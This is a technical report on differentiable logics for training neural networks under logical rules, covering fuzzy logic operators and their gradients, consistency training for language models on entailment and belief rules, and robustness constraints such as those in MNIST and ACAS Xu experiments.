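Fuzzy logics give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and training can use 1 minus a formula's degree of truth as the loss. The operation for "and" is called a t-norm. The order and grouping of its inputs do not matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and "true and b" equals b. The table gives the three best-known logics. Its definitions follow *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), except for the product "or", which is the standard definition.

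| Logic | a and b | a or b | if a then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

The last formula in the product row is the Goguen implication. Reading "if a then b" as "not a, or b" instead gives the Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + a · b.

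Earlier rule losses are special cases of losses built from fuzzy logic operators. One minus the Łukasiewicz implication a → b is max(0, a − b), which is the hinge loss of Minervini and colleagues. They combined it with the Gödel "and", which takes the lowest score in a rule's body. Rocktäschel's 2015 formula is the Reichenbach implication.

The choice of implication decides which prediction training corrects. Suppose the body has a truth value of 0.9 and the head 0.2:

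| Implication | Truth of the rule | Change per unit increase in the body | Change per unit increase in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.30 | −1 | 1 |
| Goguen | 0.22 | −0.25 | 1.11 |
| Reichenbach | 0.28 | −0.80 | 0.90 |

Under Gödel logic, training can only raise the head, even when the error is in the body. The other three also lower the body. With the Reichenbach implication, training raises the head most strongly when the body is true, which corresponds to inferring B from "if A then B" and A. It lowers the body most strongly when the head is false, which corresponds to inferring not A from "if A then B" and not B.

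Van Krieken and colleagues studied such derivatives in detail in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020). They found that operators based on the Gödel "and" are inefficient because at most one input has a non-zero derivative, so a long formula may correct only one prediction at a time. The drastic product, a t-norm that is 0 unless one of its inputs is exactly 1, has zero derivatives almost everywhere and is useless for training. *Fuzzy Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) summarises their results as showing that most operators lack derivatives that match classical inferences, but that the product-based ones have them.

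Product operators give the weakest gradient when both statements in a conjunction most need correcting. If each has a truth value of 0.1, the derivative of their product with respect to either is also only 0.1. Taking the negative logarithm, as semantic loss does, turns the product into a sum and raises the size of the derivative to 1/0.1 = 10. In Łukasiewicz logic, the gradient can vanish entirely. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two values that should both be 1 but are both 0.2. Since 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 is negative, the conjunction has a truth value of 0 and a gradient of zero, whereas the DL2 loss pushes both values up.

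The Reichenbach implication also produces large derivatives for rules that are nearly satisfied. For the typical random pair described earlier, with 0.01 for the body and 0.02 for the head, the rule has a truth value of 0.99, but the derivative with respect to the body is still −0.98. Together, such pairs can push the body's truth value down everywhere. Van Krieken and colleagues proposed passing the implication through an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. With the steepness they recommend, the curve multiplies the derivative by about 0.11 at a truth value of 0.99 and by about 2.3 at 0.5.

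Unlike semantic loss, fuzzy losses depend on how a formula is written. If A has a truth value of 0.5, product logic gives "A and A" a value of only 0.25. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to compare semantic loss with a fuzzy version of "exactly one class". They wrote the rule in two reasonable ways, but one had a truth value of 1 for every prediction and the other was always within 0.01 of 1, so neither was useful for training. This can happen in Łukasiewicz logic when the class probabilities add up to 1. "At least one class" is then fully true because the sum is 1, and "not both of these classes" is fully true because no two probabilities add up to more than 1.

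### Three properties that exclude one another

With the Gödel "and", the loss can also stay the same when one statement improves. If two statements both have a truth value of 0.5 and training raises one to 0.6, the minimum is still 0.5. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call an "and" shadow-lifting if it avoids this problem. When all the parts of a conjunction have the same non-zero value, increasing any one of them must increase the value of the whole. They worked on robots that learn tasks described in signal temporal logic, where a positive score means that the robot has completed the task and a negative score means that it has not.

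No operation on the real numbers can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. Idempotent means "A and A" has the same value as A, and associative means the grouping of the parts does not matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas argue this by comparing the scores (1, 1, 1.1) with (1, 1.1, 1.1). If grouping and repetition make no difference, both reduce to (1, 1.1), although the second set should score higher because more of its parts have improved.

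A short calculation proves the claim for differentiable operations. When A and B are equal, "A and B" rises at some rate d as B rises. Associativity and idempotence make "A and (A and B)" equal to "A and B", so their rates, d × d and d, must be equal. This means d is 0 or 1, and shadow-lifting rules out 0. By the same argument, the rate for A is also 1. Raising both by a small amount e would then raise the result by about 2e, but idempotence requires it to rise by exactly e.

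All three properties are needed for the contradiction. Addition and multiplication are associative and shadow-lifting but not idempotent, so writing the same rule twice doubles its DL2 loss. The minimum is idempotent and associative but not shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas give up associativity and use a weighted average that gives the lowest score the most weight. With their settings, scores of −1 and −1 combine to −1, while −1 and −0.5 combine to about −0.93, so improving one score raises the combined score. But −1 and 1 combine to about −0.998, so improving the second score too far lowers the combined score again. They prove that this is unavoidable given the other properties they wanted.

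They tested their shadow-lifting operation on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two places, with 25 runs per setting. In successful runs, the robot learned to complete the task 20–25% faster with their operation than with the minimum. But when the robot had no guidance towards the right route, it found a feasible solution in 60% of runs with their operation, compared with 84% with the minimum. Later work on operators for training includes Quantitative Linear Logic (2026).

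### A comparison with the same search

Published results for different logics are hard to compare because each system uses its own search and its own weight for the rule loss. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, tested DL2 and several fuzzy logics in one framework. In their previous comparison, they had scored the rules only on training data. The rules had little effect, which they attributed to a shortage of counterexamples in that data. In the 2024 study, they searched for counterexamples with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They used 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts during training, and twice as many steps in testing.

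They balanced the prediction loss and the rule loss with GradNorm, which adjusts loss weights during training so that all the losses fall at similar rates. A fixed weight would put some logics at a disadvantage because the same violation can produce losses of very different sizes, such as the 0.006 and 0.1 in the earlier example.

One experiment compared ways of scoring "a ≤ b". DL2 uses the absolute difference, so 21,000 exceeding 20,000 counts a thousand times as much as 21 exceeding 20. Flinkow and colleagues' fuzzy version divides the difference by |a| + |b|, so the two cases count equally. The experiment's rule was that no output could change by more than 0.1 when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on MNIST or 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST.

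| Loss | MNIST accuracy | MNIST constraint security | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST constraint security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 99.17% | 0.02% | 89.79% | 0.02% |
| DL2 | 92.97% | 80.82% | 79.22% | 58.14% |
| Fuzzy comparison | 91.02% | 93.47% | 75.23% | 86.89% |

Three more experiments compared the logical operators. The "groups" rule adapted the CIFAR-100 rule to German traffic signs, with groups such as speed limits and danger signs. Under the "even or odd" rule for MNIST, if the even digits together have a high probability, they must still outweigh the odd digits after the correct digit is removed, and vice versa. The "similarity" rule for CIFAR-10 contained conditions such as "if cat has a probability of at least 0.1, dog must be at least as probable as frog". Each cell gives prediction accuracy, then constraint security.

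| Logic | Groups | Even or odd | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 98.66% / 63.61% | 91.43% / 25.18% | 62.83% / 36.96% |
| DL2 | 98.27% / 88.61% | 91.50% / 72.39% | 65.54% / 61.69% |
| Gödel | 98.32% / 93.58% | 91.66% / 89.47% | 58.94% / 86.08% |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.05% / 94.21% | 90.83% / 99.93% | 18.66% / 97.07% |
| Product, Reichenbach implication | 98.27% / 92.77% | 91.10% / 99.94% | 13.06% / 13.25% |
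| Product, Goguen implication | not tested separately | 91.00% / 48.27% | 52.50% / 79.65% |

On traffic signs, every logic improved constraint security by at least 25 percentage points and reduced accuracy only slightly. The four fuzzy logics, including Yager, were within 1.5 points of each other. The tables give one result per logic with no measure of variation, so these small differences may be noise. Shadow-lifting did not predict the ranking. The product is the only fuzzy "and" in the study with this property, and its logic had the lowest constraint security of the four. DL2 also has the property and ranked last overall. But the rule contains "or" as well as "and", so DL2's weak gradient for "or" could explain its result.

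Differences between implications were much larger, but the ranking changed with the task. The Reichenbach implication had the best constraint security on the even-or-odd rule and one of the worst on the similarity rule, where the accuracy of the network trained with it fell close to the 10% expected from guessing. That network had learned to keep probabilities such as that of "cat" below the threshold, so the rule no longer applied. DL2's original similarity rule used the image's true label as its "if" part, which training cannot change, and accuracy fell by only three points.

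The Gödel result on the similarity rule shows that even a shared search does not make the comparison entirely fair. Its constraint security was 86.08%, but its constraint accuracy, measured at random points, was only 65.08%. Apart from sampling error, a perfect search could not give a higher figure than random sampling, so the search must have missed many violations. During training, the search climbs the loss of whichever logic is being tested, and a loss with many flat areas is harder to climb. Part of a logic's apparent success may therefore come from a loss that makes violations harder to find.

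The most consistent difference was that DL2 had lower constraint security than the best fuzzy logic in all five experiments, but about the same or higher accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong derivatives matter more than shadow-lifting or agreement with classical inference, and that no logic is best for every task. They suggest instead studying which properties each kind of rule needs. Affeldt and colleagues doubt that experiments alone can settle how to design such logics. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish each logic's properties, and in the process found and corrected errors in earlier work.

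## Consistent answers from language models, 2019–2026

Minervini and Riedel searched for sentence edits that made a network's predictions contradict each other. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained without such a search, on ordinary sentence pairs read in both orders and on random groups of sentences. They used a t-norm to turn the logical rules into losses. Their main model was BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further for natural language inference.

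BERT scored about 90% on the SNLI test set, but its predictions were often inconsistent with each other. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must also contradict the last. In unlabelled triples where two of BERT's predictions implied a third in this way, its actual third prediction was inconsistent with them about 46% of the time.

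### Two measures of inconsistency

Li and colleagues define two rates. A case is a pair of sentences for the symmetry of contradiction and a triple for transitivity.

global violation = cases with a broken rule / all cases

conditional violation = cases with a broken rule / cases in which the body of at least one rule holds

In the 2018 counts, DAM violated symmetry on 12.7% of all SNLI training pairs (its global rate), but on 32.8% of the 212,962 pairs for which it predicted a contradiction in at least one order (its conditional rate). A network that predicted half as many contradictions but was equally inconsistent about them would have half the global rate but the same conditional rate. The conditional rate doesn't measure how often violations occur across a dataset, so Li and colleagues want both rates to be low.

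Both measures generalise the ordinary error rate. A labelled example can be written as a rule with an empty "if" part and a "then" part stating that the network predicts the annotator's label. The empty "if" part always holds, so both measures equal the number of misclassified examples divided by the total number of examples.

The losses likewise generalise cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. Li and colleagues use the product t-norm with the Goguen implication, which gives a rule the truth value head/body, or 1 if the head is at least as large as the body. For a labelled example the body is 1, so the truth value is the probability of the correct label, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy.

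Symmetry consists of two implications, one in each direction. One of them has a truth value of 1, and the other equals the smaller probability divided by the larger. If c(A, B) is the probability that A contradicts B, the negative logarithm is:

symmetry loss = |log c(A, B) − log c(B, A)|

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is 1.50 for 0.9 and 0.2 as well as for 0.009 and 0.002. In the second case, however, the network predicts no contradiction in either order and so breaks no rule. The hinge loss would be 0.7 in the first case and 0.007 in the second.

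For three sentences, Li and colleagues use four rules, of which Minervini and Riedel had only the first:

- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.
- If A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C.
- If A is neutral towards B and B entails C, then A does not contradict C.
- If A is neutral towards B and B contradicts C, then A does not entail C.

With e for the probability of entailment, the loss for the first rule is:

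max(0, log e(A, B) + log e(B, C) − log e(A, C))

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the body has a truth value of 0.72 and the loss is log(0.72/0.3) ≈ 0.88.

### Training on swapped pairs and random captions

The rule losses need no labels, so Li and colleagues assembled three unlabelled sets. They swapped the two sentences of every labelled pair, drew 100,000 triples of image captions at random, and used the first two captions of each triple as 100,000 more pairs. They used another 100,000 triples for evaluation.

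They first trained BERT on the labelled pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI for three passes, then for three more with the rule losses added. The baseline in the table also had the three extra passes, but without the rule losses, so longer training cannot explain the differences. The results are averages over three runs that used all the labels.

| Rule losses applied to | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry violations, global | Symmetry violations, conditional | Transitivity violations, global | Transitivity violations, conditional |
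|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 90.3% | 84.0% | 19.3% | 59.7% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Swapped pairs | 90.3% | 84.1% | 6.2% | 28.1% | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Swapped pairs and caption pairs | 90.5% | 84.3% | 1.4% | 26.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Both, and caption triples | 90.2% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while global violations of symmetry fell from 19.3% to 1.1%. The rule losses also improved consistency more than labels did. With 1% of the labels and all the rule losses, BERT violated symmetry on 7.8% of pairs, compared with 19.3% for the fully labelled baseline, although its SNLI accuracy was only 80.6%. Without rule losses, increasing the labels from 1% to 100% reduced symmetry violations from 32.4% to 19.3%, but transitivity violations rose from 3.9% to 4.5%. BERT was a better language model than an older recurrent network but only about as consistent.

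### Fewer contradictions predicted

Part of the improvement came from predicting fewer contradictions. Li and colleagues counted the predictions from one run on the 100,000 evaluation pairs. The number of inconsistent pairs fell twelvefold, from 16,091 to 1,302, but the number of pairs with a contradiction predicted in at least one order also fell, from 26,803 to 5,327. The twelvefold drop is the product of a fivefold drop in how often the rule applied and a 2.5-fold drop in how often the network broke it when it applied. The number of pairs that BERT labeled neutral in both orders rose from 39,231 to 73,425.

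The pattern is starker for two of the transitivity rules.

| Rule | Global violations, before → after | Conditional violations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Entails, entails: must entail | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| Entails, contradicts: must contradict | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| Neutral, entails: must not contradict | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
| Neutral, contradicts: must not entail | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

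When the trained network's predictions satisfied the body of the second rule, which covers the Berlin example, they still violated the conclusion almost half the time. Violations became rare because the predictions satisfied the body less often, in about 0.4% of triples, down from about 3.6%. This is close to vacuous satisfaction. The combined conditional rate of 4.2% does not show this because most of the remaining cases fall under the third rule, which the network rarely violates.

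Li and colleagues expected the shift towards "neutral", since random captions seldom entail or contradict one another. That is plausible but hard to check, because under SNLI's same-event convention captions of unrelated scenes often count as contradictions. Nobody labelled the caption pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the new "neutral" predictions are correct. The labelled test sets help little, because they contain about equal numbers of the three labels. Li and colleagues also doubt that 7,000 neutral test pairs can represent all unrelated sentences.

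Without labelled data, the rule losses can drive every prediction to "neutral", which satisfies symmetry and all four transitivity rules. For the same reason, the caption losses needed small weights: 0.1 for pairs and 0.001 for triples when training used all the labels, and even smaller weights when labels were scarce. Larger weights noticeably reduced accuracy on the development set.

### Was the search needed?

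Training on swapped pairs, the simple alternative that Minervini and Riedel did not test, removed about two thirds of the global symmetry violations on caption pairs that were not in the training data. It also takes much less computation, since it processes each pair one more time instead of running a new search for every batch.

No experiment compares the two methods on the same network. Minervini and Riedel mainly measured accuracy on hand-labelled pairs chosen for their inconsistency and found large gains, so their results are better evidence that the corrected answers were right. Li and colleagues later measured mainly agreement on unlabelled captions, which better shows how common violations remain on sentences that nobody selected. Neither method changed SNLI accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points.

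Random sentences work less well for transitivity than for symmetry. During the first pass with all the labels, the symmetry loss was positive for 98.7% of swapped pairs and 97.6% of caption pairs, but the transitivity loss was positive for only 6.8% of triples. The remaining triples gave the network no training signal, because the rule's two conditions rarely hold together. A search could find more informative triples, as it did in knowledge graphs, but Li and colleagues did not try one. They note that it is hard to produce new sentences that are both meaningful and difficult for the model.

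### Rules for large language models

Large language models still contradict themselves. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) tests eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a new benchmark of 493 sets of logically related questions. The models often accepted "if A then B" but rejected its contrapositive, "if not B then not A", or accepted each step of a chain of reasoning but not its conclusion. GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2, so consistency does not simply rise with general ability.

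Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tuned smaller models to reduce such contradictions. They ask a model, for example, "Is an albatross a bird?" and use the probability that it answers yes as the model's probability for that fact. They then train with semantic loss to raise the probability that a logical formula holds. If f₁ and f₂ have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that "if f₁ then f₂" holds is 1 − p₁(1 − p₂), the same expression that Rocktäschel and colleagues maximised in 2015.

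A model can reduce this loss by satisfying a rule vacuously, which means denying its premise. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.3 to "an albatross can fly". The rule that the first implies the second then has probability 0.37. Lowering the first probability to 0.1 raises the rule's probability to 0.93, although the model has now learned something false. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this by adding the known truth value of the premise to the formula. If the premise is known to be true, the formula is satisfied only when both statements are true, which has probability p₁ · p₂. This is 0.27 at first and falls to 0.03 when the first probability drops to 0.1, so training has to raise both probabilities.

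When the rule's body is true, then, the loss amounts to cross-entropy on two facts, one from the dataset and one deduced from the rule. The fullest version of their formula also requires the model to give opposite answers to each fact and its negation. A true body determines all four of these answers, so the loss still amounts to cross-entropy.

The rules and facts come from BeliefBank, a collection of statements about everyday things. The training set has 1,072 facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and yields 14,005 groundings of the rules. The test set has 12,636 facts about 85 other entities, mostly animals. Calanzone and colleagues train on groundings derived from the known facts and do not search for those on which the model is most inconsistent, so they did not test whether an adversarial search would help a large language model.

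The first experiment used Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. F1 measures how well the model identifies true facts, and implication consistency is 1 minus the conditional violation rate.

| Training of Macaw | F1 on facts | Implication consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with a solver correcting the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy, without the facts that occur only in heads | 0.03 | 0.72 |
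| Semantic loss, same facts plus rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy, 75% of all training facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The solver is part of ConCoRD, a 2022 system that changes a model's answers at prediction time to make them as consistent as possible. Semantic loss did better and needs no solver afterwards, which cut the time for answering the questions from 3,669 to 2,405 seconds. The last row suggests that the rules helped mainly by supplying missing labels, because ordinary training did about as well once it included most of the facts that the rules imply. The experiments do not include a direct test of this, which would be to deduce the implied facts first and then train on them with cross-entropy.

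### What carries over

The second experiment used LLaMA models and tested whether training on one kind of rule improves scores on other kinds. A reverse implication restates a rule with negated sentences, such as "if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism". The scores are averages over four ways of wording the answers, and 1 is best.

| Model and training | F1 on facts | Implication | Reverse implication | Negation |
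|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, none | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA-2 70B, none | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, none | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B, both | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

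Consistency carried over well to new entities but poorly to new kinds of rule. The model trained on implications was almost perfectly consistent on implications about entities absent from training, yet it gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on negation alone lowered implication consistency from 0.45 to 0.14. Only training on both kinds of rule produced good scores throughout, but it made the model somewhat less accurate on facts. Calanzone and colleagues recommend training on the rules that an application needs, or on all of them when in doubt. They report no harm to fluency, although LLaMA-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 52.3 to 62.2.

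The scores also depended strongly on the wording of the answers, which the averages don't show. Training used the answers "true/false" and "yes/no". With these, the model trained on negation scored 0.92 and 1.00 on negation, but with "correct/incorrect" and "right/wrong" it scored 0.01 and 0.00. The scores of the model trained on both rules varied much less, from 0.76 to 0.91 across all four pairs.

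Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the success on new entities may be partly due to their similarity to the old ones. They also ran a harder test using ConceptNet, a large graph of general knowledge. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on properties of six broad categories, such as "dog" and "car", and tested it on 432 narrower categories that should inherit those properties. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72. Consistency rose from 0.63 to 0.80 for implication and from 0.26 to 0.42 for negation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 for reverse implication.

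### Answers that agree and are false

A model's answers can be consistent and all be wrong. For example, a model might answer that an albatross is a flower, that an albatross is a plant, and that the statement "an albatross is not a flower" is false. These answers satisfy both the rule that flowers are plants and the rule for negation, so training on a rule loss alone would not correct them.

The third row of the Macaw table shows a milder version of this in practice. About nine tenths of the BeliefBank facts are false, and after cross-entropy training on part of them, Macaw answered "no" to nearly everything. Its F1 was 0.03, but it still scored 0.72 for consistency. A model that always answered "no" would never violate an implication between positive statements, because it would never answer "yes" to the premise.

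A model can also satisfy every implication by always answering "yes", since it then accepts every head. This complicates the most ambitious transfer test, on EntailmentBank, which contains 302 trees of scientific statements that imply one another. Calanzone and colleagues tested the LLaMA-2 models trained on BeliefBank on these trees without further training. The model trained on implications satisfied 98% of the steps, averaged over two answer wordings. With "yes/no", however, it answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and its other 78 answers were invalid. The model trained only on negation behaved almost identically with this wording, answering "yes" to 2,538 statements and "no" to none, and it satisfied 99% of the steps without having learned any implications.

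The implication-trained model's F1 of 0.98 on BeliefBank shows that it does not accept every statement. But EntailmentBank treats every statement as true, so neither the model's consistency score nor its accuracy there can show whether it judged the statements or simply agreed with them all. The model trained on both rules answered "no" to 486 statements and satisfied only 69% of the single-step implications, compared with 87% for the untrained model. On trees five steps deep, it still scored 69%, while the untrained model dropped to 63%.

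## Training against the worst input in a specified region, 2021–2025

A rule for a network that reads pixels or sensor measurements usually covers a continuous region of inputs, whereas a rule about an albatross covers only a few sentences. It has the form "for every input x in region P, the output satisfies Q". Standard adversarial training already targets one such rule, in which P is a small box around a training image and Q is the condition that the image keeps its class. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers identified the rule that each of several training methods targets, then built a method that lets the user choose P and Q.

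### Four definitions of robustness

A network is robust, roughly, if a small change to its input has little effect on its output. Casadio and colleagues showed that training methods rely on four different versions of this idea, and wrote each as a rule about every input x within a distance ε of a data point x̂. In the table, f(x) is the network's output for x.

| Definition | What must hold for every x within ε of x̂ | Training method |
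|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class scores at least η | A DL2 loss |
| Standard robustness | f(x) differs from f(x̂) by at most δ | Adversarial training |
| Lipschitz robustness | f(x) differs from f(x̂) by at most L times the distance between x and x̂ | Limits on how steeply the output can change, for example through the weight matrices |

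Adversarial training corresponds only loosely to standard robustness, because the usual search maximises the loss against the correct label rather than the change in output. If the cross-entropy loss stays below −log 0.52 ≈ 0.65 throughout the region, the correct class always has a probability above 0.52, which is strong classification robustness.

Casadio and colleagues also state that classification robustness cannot serve as a DL2 loss because picking the highest score is not differentiable. In 2026, however, Flinkow and colleagues trained on it by writing it as comparisons between the correct class and each of the others.

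Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because it limits the change in output to L times the distance between x and x̂, which is at most ε. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, for example, δ is 1. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the output to change by δ however close x is to x̂. With δ = 1, the output may change by 1 when the input moves by only 0.001, which would require an L of at least 1,000.

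Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and η is above 0.5. With η = 0.52, for example, the correct class has at least 0.52, so the others share at most 0.48. With η = 0.4, another class could have 0.45 and win. The converse fails for η above 0.5, since the correct class can win with a probability of 0.4 if two other classes have 0.3 each.

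Neither of the two classification definitions implies standard or Lipschitz robustness, or follows from them. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the network now answers 9, the network violates classification robustness, although its output has barely changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the class stays the same but the output changes greatly.

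They add that the definitions agree on confident predictions, but strictly this is true in only one direction. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2δ and no score changes by more than δ, the correct class must keep the highest score. But if its score drops from 99% to 55%, the predicted class stays the same, while standard robustness is violated for any δ below 0.44.

The classification rules can contradict each other. If two training images with different labels differ by less than 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them lies in both boxes and would have to belong to both classes. Standard and Lipschitz robustness avoid this because they compare the output only with the network's own output at x̂. For the same reason, they don't require the answer to be right, and a network that gives every image the same output satisfies both. Casadio and colleagues prefer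 to separate robustness from accuracy, which they leave to the prediction loss.

### Training for one definition and testing another

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs, then used PGD to look for violations of each definition of robustness. Training with the strong classification loss did not help against attacks on standard robustness. They report much the same for the standard robustness loss against attacks on strong classification robustness, although they note in an appendix that this loss gives some protection against both kinds of attack. A solver gave similar results on Fashion-MNIST. After training with the standard robustness loss, it proved standard robustness for 65.8% of test images but classification robustness for only 2%.

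The network trained for Lipschitz robustness resisted attacks on both standard and Lipschitz robustness better than the one trained for standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for the stronger property even if they only need the weaker one. But training used L = 10 and ε = 0.1, so the Lipschitz loss penalized output changes larger than 1, while the standard robustness loss allowed changes of up to 10. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the tighter limit rather than the form of the constraint. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

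The networks also had no softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, because the solver could not handle it. Their scores could range from −100 to 100, so a score of 0.6 for the correct class did not prevent another class from scoring 5. Strong classification robustness therefore no longer implied classification robustness, which may be one reason why training for the former did so little to improve the latter.

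The next table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a search that takes a single large step.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Random augmentation | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| FGSM augmentation | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Standard robustness loss | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Strong classification loss | 88.1% | 91.9% |
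| Lipschitz loss | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Only adversarial training lowered accuracy substantially, by 8.9 percentage points on traffic signs, but it also gave the best protection against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness. It replaced the ordinary loss with the worst-case loss. The rule losses were added to the ordinary loss with a weight of only 0.2, which probably explains why they lowered accuracy less and had a weaker effect.

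### From a formula to a region and a loss

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues combined a search over any box-shaped region with a loss for any formula about the output. Their method accepts rules of the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where P may refer only to the inputs and Q only to the outputs.

Let B be the set of inputs that satisfy P. As at the start of the report, the objective adds the largest rule loss in a region to the prediction loss, but now P defines the region B and Q defines the rule loss. B can be different for each data point, like a box around an image, or the same for all of them, in which case the largest rule loss is a single number that does not depend on the data. Affeldt and colleagues credit a similar objective to DL2, which already allowed boxes of any shape, but its developers ran experiments only on regions around data points.

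The "if" part of the rule, P, now defines the region to search and no longer appears in the loss. Because P contains no network outputs, changing the weights cannot make it false. This prevents the failure seen with the entailment rules, where networks could satisfy "if A contradicts B" by no longer predicting contradictions. A similar failure is still possible if Q itself contains an "if" about the outputs.

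The method builds B from conditions that each put a lower and an upper bound on one input. Each condition gives a box in which every other input keeps its full range, by default the range found in the data. "And" becomes the intersection of two regions, "or" their union and "not" the complement. Of these, only the intersection of two boxes is always a box. The condition "speed below 100 or speed above 300" gives two separate boxes, which the software cannot store together because it keeps only one lower and one upper bound per input. A user can avoid this problem by splitting the rule, because "if P₁ or P₂, then Q" means the same as "if P₁, then Q" together with "if P₂, then Q".

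### The rule for a distant, slower intruder

Flinkow and colleagues illustrate the translation with a rule for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. If the intruder is distant and much slower than the network's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five. In this benchmark a high score marks a bad action, so the rule forbids the network to rank "clear of conflict" as the worst choice. The "if" part gives these bounds:

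| Input | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 55,947.691 ft | largest permitted value |
| Two angles | smallest permitted value | largest permitted value |
| Speed of own aircraft | 1,145 ft/s | largest permitted value |
| Speed of intruder | smallest permitted value | 60 ft/s |

The preprint misprints the last row. It lists 60 ft/s as a lower bound and leaves the upper bound at its default, which would select intruders flying at 60 ft/s or faster instead of the slower ones the rule is about.

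The "then" part requires "clear of conflict" to score lower than at least one of "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" or "strong right". DL2 turns this "or" into a product of four gaps, like the one in the earlier example. The preprint's overview of logics swaps the DL2 operators, using a sum for "or". *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) uses the sum for "and", as DL2's developers do. A sum of the four gaps would reach zero only when "clear of conflict" scored no higher than any other advisory. That would force the network to treat it as the best action, when the rule only requires that it not be the worst.

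Flinkow and colleagues did not train a network on this rule, because the ACAS Xu training data are not public. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on a controller for a small drone.

### Results on MNIST

The MNIST rule was standard robustness, which here means that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 may change each output by at most 0.05. The region for each image is a box around it, limited to pixel values between 0 and 1, so a pixel with a value of 0.9 may vary between 0.6 and 1.

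| Measure | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 99.30% | 96.96% | 86.27% |
| Constraint accuracy | 85.64% | 98.08% | 99.15% |
| Constraint security | 0.49% | 92.38% | 92.18% |

Both rule losses raised constraint security to about 92%, but the share of misclassified digits rose from 0.70% to 3.04% with DL2 and to 13.73% with the fuzzy loss. Since the rule is a single comparison without "and" or "or", this difference must come from how each logic scores a comparison, or from how heavily that score was weighted relative to the prediction loss.

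For each network, the table shows whichever of the last ten epochs had the highest product of the three percentages. All three come from the test set, so choosing the epoch this way makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new images. This selection cannot explain a rise from 0.49% to 92%, but it is one more reason to ignore the 0.2-point difference between the two logics.

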